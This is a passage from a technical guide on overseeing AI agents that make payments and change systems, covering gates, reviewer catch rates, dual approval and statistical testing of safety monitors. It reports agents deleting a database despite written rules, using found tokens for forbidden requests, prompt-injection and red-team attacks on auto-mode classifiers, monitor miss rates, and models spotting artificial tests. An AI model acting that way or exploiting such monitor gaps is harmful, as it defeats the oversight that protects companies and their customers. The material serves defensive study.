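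A hold can prevent a loss only if someone discovers the error before the hold ends. If *F*(*T*) is the share of errors discovered within time *T*, a hold of length *T* can prevent at most that share of the losses. Harlow might not notice a missing payment until it was overdue, so waiting three days would rarely expose the altered invoice, but phoning Harlow during those three days probably would. In romance scams, where the payer trusts the thief, UK Finance reports that victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realize what has happened, so a short pause without any enquiry wouldn't help them much.

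People tend to notice errors in live systems sooner. If the hosting provider announces a deletion and waits 48 hours before carrying it out, as Railway now does, the team responsible has a fair chance of seeing that the target is wrong, provided they receive the announcement somewhere other than in the agent's own log.

### Expiring credentials and staged releases

An expiry time limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential is useful. If the company issues a new one-hour credential for each of its 60 administrator tasks a month, a valid credential exists for at most 60 of the month's 730 hours, or about 8%. An agent can still do damage within a credential's one-hour life (the one that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds), so the company should also restrict each credential to one system and one kind of operation.

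NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, suggests limiting some accounts to certain days or times of day. Such a limit could have stopped the orders that left Dhaka late in the evening, if a system outside the thieves' control had enforced it. NIST also points out that withdrawing access may not take effect until the next time a resource is opened, so an agent with a file or session already open might keep using it. A credential that expires halfway through a database change can also leave the data in a worse state than before.

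The company can reduce the possible loss from new software by releasing it in stages. It gives the new version to 1% of customers, watches for errors, and then either extends the release or rolls it back to the old version. If a bad release to everyone would cost $200,000, stopping it at 1% might limit the loss to about $2,000, which is too little to justify the cost of reviewing every deployment beforehand.

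A staged release also gives the company a baseline. It makes only 120 deployments a month, but its customers may send a million requests a day, and perhaps 0.1% of those normally fail. In one hour, 1% of customers would send about 417 requests, and normally fewer than one would fail. If the new version breaks 5% of requests, about 21 would fail. Ordinary anomaly detection can detect that difference, even though it couldn't have assessed the deployment itself.

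Some faults would still get through, such as one that appears only at the end of the month or one that leaks data without causing errors. Rolling back doesn't restore data that the new version deleted or unsend emails that it sent. A company can test payments in a similar way. Before the first large transfer to a new account, it can send one dollar and call the supplier, on a phone number it already had, to ask whether the money arrived.

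### Written rules and enforced gates

Many teams write their limits in a rules file, a page of instructions that a coding agent reads when it starts work. PocketOS's agent deleted the database despite written instructions against destructive commands. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter between the agent and a simulated service. The gate contained no AI model and blocked every request on a fixed list, recording each attempt.

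Dhuri gave three coding agents small tasks that included temptations. The first was a forbidden way to submit or retrieve data after the service had refused the normal request. The second was a destructive administrator command, with a powerful access token in a file the task didn't require. The third was a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address. The fourth involved an unneeded software package and had no gate. The agents ran without permission prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure which actions those prompts would have stopped.

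| Condition | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, no rules file | 45 | 3 | The gate blocked every request |
| Gate and rules file | 45 | 2 | The gate blocked every request |
| No gate, neutral file | 45 | 7 | Requests reached the service, which refused them in 3 runs |

All five attempts behind the gate came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one run it sent seven requests, and the gate blocked all seven.

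The experiment can't settle whether the rules file made agents less likely to try, because an error in Dhuri's script put all the runs behind the gate, both with and without the file. With 15 runs per condition for each temptation, the difference between 3 attempts and 2 means very little. OpenCode's runs hint that the file had some effect. In all five of its runs without the file, OpenCode used a token it had found, but with the file it tried only once, and the gate stopped it.

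Dhuri also cites a more direct comparison using ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in such files into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

A rules file can also do harm if an agent interprets it differently than its author intended. One line in Dhuri's file concerned requests that a program might send twice. Codex CLI applied that line to parts of the program where the task didn't require it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points.

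A gate applies the same rule to every agent, but it stops only the requests on its list. Dhuri had built the temptations and so could list every forbidden request in advance. The company can likewise list transfers above $100,000 or deletions of a named database. It will have more trouble listing every request that could shorten a backup period, so it still needs people to review some actions.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

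The cost rule assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of errors. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which people did far worse. An outside vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code on set tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The displayed command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

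The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The table shows how these catch rates change the cost rule if a review still costs $50.

| Share of errors caught | Threshold for a $200,000 loss | Threshold for a $2,000 loss |
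|---|---|---|
| 90%, as assumed | 0.028% | 2.8% |
| 17%, early in a session | 0.15% | 15% |
| 13.6%, average | 0.18% | 18% |
| 5%, after 50 prompts | 0.5% | 50% |

If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong transfers, each review of a $200,000 transfer costs $50 and saves an average of $27, so reviewing every transfer loses money. The company breaks even if reviewers catch 25%. A quick glance at a prompt costs perhaps 50 cents and would still be worth doing at a 13.6% catch rate. But it would let through 86% of the wrong transfers, and the company might believe that someone had checked them.

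Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose and known more about what each command affected. Both are good reasons not to use 13.6% as the catch rate for a company's own staff. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the same kind of tester did worse after more prompts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but wants more independent evidence on how well auto mode protects against prompt injection. Willison also notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Because leading models are so good at finding ways through firewalls, Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

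Users seem to show the same habit in practice. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those requests are probably harmless. By June 2026, 62% of users had used a setting that skips permission checks or had turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally.

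### Why people miss what is rare

The testers may have done poorly partly because dangerous commands are rare. People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured the effect in image searches, where misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

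*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report them. This reluctance grew about as much in professionals as in novices. The paper found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other things. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. In most of the studies, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of cases, far more often than the company's 0.1%.

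This reluctance makes sense when a false alarm is as bad as a miss, but for large transfers it isn't. To keep expected costs low, a reviewer should question a transfer when

P(evidence | wrong) / P(evidence | acceptable) > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 0.1% of transfers are wrong and a false alarm costs as much as a missed error, the reviewer should phone the supplier only when the evidence is more than 999 times as likely for a wrong transfer as for an acceptable one. If the call costs $50 and a missed error costs $200,000, the ratio has to exceed only 0.25, so the reviewer should call even about a transfer that looks somewhat safer than average. Few people would do that by instinct, so the company should make the call a fixed part of the review.

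In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found that participants missed rare targets mainly because their minds wandered (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering, splitting the display into two parts, and showing people which areas they hadn't yet looked at. An approval button that stays disabled for ten seconds may therefore achieve little.

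Adding known targets helps people find rare ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the Ts in those trials when the researchers added trials with known targets and pointed out each known target afterwards. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on every trial worsened the tendency to miss rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. The added trials have the opposite effect because they make targets seem common.

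Airports already insert artificial images of weapons into X-rays of bags. The company could similarly add 20 imitation errors a month to its 200 reviews, as long as none could reach the bank. This would raise the share of reviewed actions that are wrong from 0.1% to about 9%. The imitations would have to resemble the real errors. In Becker and colleagues' study, students looking for two letters improved mainly at finding the one that appeared often in the added trials. Practice at spotting wrong amounts may not help a reviewer notice a wrong account.

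### Preparing ten reviews a day

Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of its permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and comes up much less often than a prompt, so users may give it more thought. The higher rejection rate shows that the same people will object to an agent's proposals when the question is worth reading. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangerous actions, since people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach.

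The company has only ten consequential actions per working day, few enough to review. But a reviewer who just looks for anything odd would go five months on average between errors, and would probably come to expect none.

A better review requires the reviewer to find out something specific. For a transfer, the reviewer could phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, ask for the account number and type it in before seeing the one on the invoice. Software would then compare the two. An inattentive reviewer can click "approve" but can't supply the account number without making the call. For a deployment, the reviewer could name the database that the tests will use and the person who can roll the release back. The screen should already show the record described earlier, with the agent, requester, target and effect, so that the reviewer can concentrate on facts that software can't check.

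In a study by Taylor and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe, people were asked to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. This method would be impractical at an airport because it would raise an alarm for every bag, but it would be practical for the company. A reviewer could choose the most doubtful of each day's ten actions and investigate it further, which would add about 20 checks a month.

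The follow-up should bring in new information, such as a call to the person who made the request. In a later experiment, people first picked the most likely item and then decided whether it was a target, and the effect returned at the second step. The experiments used searches for shapes and letters, so the company would have to test whether the method works for payments.

If actions go ahead automatically when a reviewer hasn't responded within an hour, they will go unreviewed whenever reviewers are too busy to respond in time. Holding actions until a reviewer responds avoids this, and someone will notice if a backlog builds up.

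### When to require a second approval

The obvious answer to one unreliable reviewer is a second one. If two reviewers work independently and catch shares *c*₁ and *c*₂ of errors, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)

Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, so the second adds only 9 percentage points. At an error rate of 0.1%, that saves an average of $18 on a $200,000 transfer, but the second review costs $50. It is worth the cost only for transfers above about $556,000. Adding a person also doesn't fix a review that nobody takes seriously, because two people who each catch 13.6% of errors would together catch only 25%, at a cost of $100 a transfer.

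Real reviewers are seldom independent. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. That is 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so the testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed. Together the two would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier's 89.0%. In research on rare targets, Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which a second searcher didn't.

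Two approvers will be more independent if they check different things. One could confirm the account number with the supplier while the other confirms that the company received the goods. If both read the same altered invoice, they will probably both accept it. The same applies to a second approval by an AI model, especially one from the same developer as the agent.

Dual approval is also meant to stop one dishonest person from acting alone, which the cost rule doesn't account for. NIST recommends requiring two authorized people to approve certain actions as a defense against insider threats, and suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people can't easily conspire. An agent's request shouldn't count as one of the approvals. If the finance manager tells an agent to make a payment and then approves it, only one person has agreed to it.

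Two dishonest or frightened people can still defeat the rule. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) begins with two robberies. In 1983, thieves at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport threatened the two guards who each knew part of the vault's combination. An employee had told the thieves which guards to threaten. In 2004, a gang in Belfast held the families of two Northern Bank officials who both had keys to the vault, and forced the officials to help steal £26.5 million. A cap would have limited such losses whatever the two people did, so the company should have both a cap and two approvers for its largest payments.

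A second approval also takes time, and NIST tells organizations to consider the danger of waiting when safety requires an immediate response. A security fix at 2 a.m. may be too urgent to wait for a second engineer. For emergencies, NIST describes an audited override, which lets people in named roles bypass the control under conditions set in advance and keeps a record of each bypass. The company should give this power only to people, not agents, and someone other than the person who used it should read the record the next morning. If overrides become common, the company should find a faster second approver.

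## Testing a monitor when real failures are almost never seen

Whether a review or a monitor is worth its cost depends on the share of wrong actions it catches. The company can't get that figure from its own records, because at the assumed error rate its agents make one wrong large transfer every 50 months. It has to use other organizations' failures or plant imitation failures, and then work out how much it can conclude from a small number of cases.

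### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases. Another 52 actions of the same kind could easily have produced 6 misses or 12. A 95% confidence interval turns this uncertainty into a range, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For a measured rate *m* in *n* cases, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

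(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The monitor missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

On 1,000 synthetic data leaks, auto mode missed 5.7%, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. This estimate is more precise than the one for overeager actions, but less useful. The two intervals don't overlap, so the miss rate probably depends on the kind of case, and testing thousands more synthetic leaks wouldn't reveal the rate for overeager actions.

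### Planning a seeded test

The company can run a seeded test by planting harmless imitations of wrong actions and counting how many the monitor catches. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if a monitor misses 5% of the imitations, its chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. After 59 catches and no misses, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on actions like these is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 catches and no misses.

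A monitor that misses only 2% of wrong actions would still miss at least one of the 59 about 70% of the time, and so fail a test that requires a perfect score. The company can instead plant 93 and allow up to one miss, or 124 and allow up to two, but it has to choose which test to run before it starts. If it plans for 59 but extends the test to 93 after one miss, a monitor with a 5% miss rate will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

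Software that judges written records can check 59 copies in an afternoon. Testing human reviewers takes much longer, because they would notice a sudden increase in bad payments. The table shows how long this testing takes when agents make 20 real transfers a month.

| Imitation transfers per month | Share of reviewed transfers that are imitations | Months to plant 59 | Months to plant 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
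| 2 | 9% | 30 | 47 |
| 5 | 20% | 12 | 19 |
| 20 | 50% | 3 | 5 |

If the company plants 20 imitations a month among all 200 consequential actions, it will reach 59 in three months. But if the imitations follow the usual mix of actions, only two a month will be transfers, so the combined figure could look good even if reviewers are bad at checking transfers. Planting five imitation transfers a month seems a reasonable compromise, though reaching 59 would take about a year, and the reviewers and their tools may change in that time.

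### Planting errors without causing harm

An imitation has to look like a wrong action until it would take effect, and then do nothing. The planted commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers worked this way. For a transfer, the company can put a fake payment in the reviewer's queue and have separate software block it before it reaches the bank. The payee's account should also belong to the company, in case the block fails. For a credential, the company can use a key that opens an empty system.

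People outside the review team may need to know about the test. For example, a reviewer who follows the procedure will phone Harlow about a planted Harlow invoice, so someone there has to expect the call. One person outside the team should also keep the list of imitations and remove them from the logs before anyone uses the logs as a baseline.

The company should choose test dates at random and vary the errors so that reviewers can't predict the tests. It should tell reviewers that a payment was a test only after they have approved or stopped it. Reviewers who suspect a test should still treat the payment as real, because otherwise they could mistake a real theft for a test and let it through.

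Planting errors also changes the miss rate, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. A miss rate measured while one transfer in five is a planted error probably won't hold after the planting stops, so the company should keep planting errors at the same rate permanently.

The imitations also have to resemble their surroundings. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) calls this approach injection testing and gives an example that shows how it can go wrong. Researchers had emails from 167 people and a method that looked for personality traits in word use. They didn't know whether any of the senders was a threat, so they added writing by six notorious people, including the spy Aldrich Ames and the eighteenth-century traitor Benedict Arnold. The six got the six highest scores for neuroticism.

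But almost any method could have separated Benedict Arnold's writing from modern office email. The sample from another spy, Anna Chapman, had 82 words, while the average sender had about 31,000. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the added texts differed from the emails in format, period and culture.

AI models can also spot artificial tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own sessions and identify which came from tests. It labeled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Many tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The company's safest choice is to change one detail in a real record, such as the account number on last month's Harlow invoice.

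### What each source of cases leaves out

Imitations reveal only how well a monitor catches the errors their author thought of. Other sources have different gaps.

| Source of cases | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | Errors that agents really make | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Volunteers imitating insiders | Realistic behavior among real work | Real motives, and most errors typical of agents |
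| Synthetic data | Many cases with known answers | Much of the variety of real work |
| Attacks written by outsiders | Failures the developer hadn't considered | How often such failures occur |

Anthropic's 52 real cases include only actions that somebody noticed. If unnoticed ones are also harder for the monitor to catch, its true miss rate is above 17%, and a confidence interval can't correct for that.

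Volunteers are expensive, so tests use few of them. Google's test of Facade had 15, and catching four of them gives a confidence interval of about 11% to 52% for the catch rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because up to four volunteers worked on each scenario and Kantchelian and colleagues encouraged them to collaborate, and teammates who make the same searches don't provide independent evidence. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) describes an older dataset, APEX 2007, which had eight analysts doing honest work and five imitating insiders.

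When nobody knows which cases are bad, a company can compare a monitor's judgments with experts' judgments. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a study in which ten experts rated the risk in 24 written cases about employees. A model that weighted warning signs differently explained 60% of the variation in their ratings, while counting the signs explained 26%. Such a comparison shows whether a monitor agrees with experts, who may miss the same things it does. Experts can also check the alarms a monitor raises, but they can't read everything it let through, so they may not find the cases it missed.

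### Attacks that the developer hasn't seen

Developers tend to fix the failures they know about, so a test is more informative if someone else writes the cases and withholds some of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, describes a pilot of this kind in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). It inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them.

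Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then improved the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo tested the monitor again, including on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that on the separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

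The withheld set matters most here, because Anthropic could have tuned the monitor to the shared attacks. If the miss rate on the withheld set also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8%:

12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02 ≈ 7.8%

That would mean most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. But neither company published the number of attacks. With 100 in the withheld set, the new version would have caught about six more and missed about two that the old one had caught, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000, it would have been about 60 and 18, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

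Another outside test shows why the agent's own failure rate matters. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections in 72 scenarios, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate is probably below 0.4% if the runs were independent, but it could be as high as 4% if runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way.

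This result also provides very little evidence about the monitor. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average. If that average covers the same three models, about 2 of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to stop. The test was more informative about OpenAI's monitor, because 19% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.8% succeeded with automatic review. Automatic review apparently stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

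Neither exercise shows how often such attacks will happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that finding a failure doesn't reveal its probability. The company can use outsiders' attacks to find weaknesses and compare versions of a monitor, but it shouldn't use the 7% as the miss rate for large transfers in its cost calculations.

### Artificial employees and false alarms

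Most of these tests measure misses. Measuring false alarms requires realistic normal activity, which the CERT dataset, the best-known insider-threat dataset, may lack. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon created it with partners because companies rarely share logs of their employees' behavior. *Insight-LLM* (2025) describes one version, in which 1,000 simulated employees perform 32.8 million activities over 18 months. Experts added 7,316 abnormal activities by 70 of the employees. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) describes another version, which has only 5 insiders among 4,000 users.

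Kantchelian and colleagues criticize the normal activity in this dataset. A program generated it by drawing actions at random from assumed probabilities, while Google's real employees behave in far more varied and unpredictable ways. Legitimate work can look strange and cause a false alarm, for example when an accountant suddenly opens ten-year-old engineering contracts because a supplier has sued. Simulated employees rarely do such things, so a detector may raise fewer false alarms on the dataset than at a real company. Kantchelian and colleagues add that even on this data, many published systems have false positive rates of around 1%, which is too high for Google.

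*Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013), which introduced the approach behind the CERT dataset, discusses the limits of synthetic data and what realism should mean. Some later users of the dataset have been less careful. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) calls CERT a real enterprise dataset and reports a reduction in false alarms from about 80 a day to 6. The reduction may be genuine, but CERT is synthetic, so a company shouldn't expect to see only six false alarms a day when monitoring its own staff.

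Newer datasets try to make the activity more realistic. For *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the employees of a 20-person organization in three industries, with meetings, emails and daily plans, and simulated 15 kinds of insider attack. Existing detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and the share of attacks caught, averaged 0.83 on this data and 0.99 on CERT, which supports the view that CERT is too easy. But about 5 billion of the new dataset's 25 billion log entries come from attacks, so it can't show what precision would be when wrong actions are rare. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes CERT for other reasons, including its lack of modern records such as workplace chat, and offers a synthetic benchmark that can generate new cases.

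Synthetic data can also make failures look harder to detect than they are, as when Rimal's artificial records made tool misuse look almost undetectable. The company can avoid much of the problem by measuring false alarms on its own real work and misses on planted errors.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Tests of the agent can help with another unknown, the error rate of 1 in 1,000 that the company has assumed so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures that don't appear in testing. An agent that handles a request correctly once might still fail on it one time in a thousand. They therefore estimate the probability of failure, *p*, for each test request and convert it to a score:

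*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score above each one:

log(share scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests. Extreme value theory justifies this extension and also gave the curve for very large transfers.

Suppose the company tests an agent on 1,000 invoices. On one invoice in 100, the agent has at least a 0.01% chance of paying the wrong account, and on one in 1,000, it has at least a 1% chance. If this trend continues, the chance will be at least 10% on one invoice in 10,000 and at least 32% on one in 100,000. An ordinary test with one run per invoice would probably have found no failures.

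Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes they tried for these requests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. An error of up to tenfold may be acceptable in a warning, but it is large for a company deciding whether a $50 review is worth the money.

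The method also needs very small probabilities as input, and measuring a 0.01% chance by simple repetition takes tens of thousands of runs per invoice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs with importance sampling. It draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain bad answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this technique, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the technique requires access to the model's internal numbers, and small changes in wording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude.

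The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both assumptions. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tried, in one example by a factor of about 60.

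They propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. But this training needs many cases that resemble later use, which the company doesn't have for transfers. If its 1,000 test invoices are all in dollars, the company may learn nothing from them about the first one in yen, however carefully it fits the line.

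Another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to divide it into less rare stages. If one prompt in ten produces a somewhat bad result, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and so on, the probability after four stages is 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

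Williams and colleagues test a new model in conditions closer to real use. They take past conversations with an OpenAI model, have the new model write the next response, and count the misbehavior. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2. The method will probably miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

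Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the outside world, and a test can't send real payments. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had the original session, the project's files and other records, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

The company could replay each of its 2,400 consequential actions from the past year ten times, with a simulated bank and simulated servers. At the assumed error rate, this would produce about 24 wrong actions, compared with two or three in a year of real work. Software could find many of the wrong transfers by comparing the payee and amount with the payment that someone had already checked. The company could then test its monitor on these errors, which would be mistakes its own agents make. However, ten replays of one invoice would be much weaker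 evidence than ten different invoices.

### A checklist for reported figures

Before relying on a monitor's published miss rate or false positive rate, the company should ask:

- **How many separate cases does the figure cover?** A rate without a denominator has no confidence interval. The 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test came from 72 scenarios, and the smaller number is the safer one to use.
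- **Who wrote the cases, and had the developer seen them?** Results on withheld cases from outsiders are better evidence that an improvement will carry over to new failures. Real incidents are better evidence about everyday mistakes, but only the ones people notice.
- **What counted as a catch?** Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent makes a risky change or when it runs or publishes that change. A test that accepts only the earlier moment will report more misses. For a transfer, an alarm after the money has gone should count as a miss.
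- **Which wrong actions did the monitor never examine?** If a share *u* bypasses it and it misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*. In AmPermBench, 37% of the actions that changed something never reached auto mode's classifier. If the same were true of the company's wrong actions, a miss rate of 17% on the others would become about 48% overall.
- **How many false alarms came from consequential actions alone?** A low rate on file edits and searches doesn't answer this. To show with 95% confidence that the rate on consequential actions is below 0.4%, the company would need about 750 acceptable ones without a false alarm, or nearly four months of its own records.
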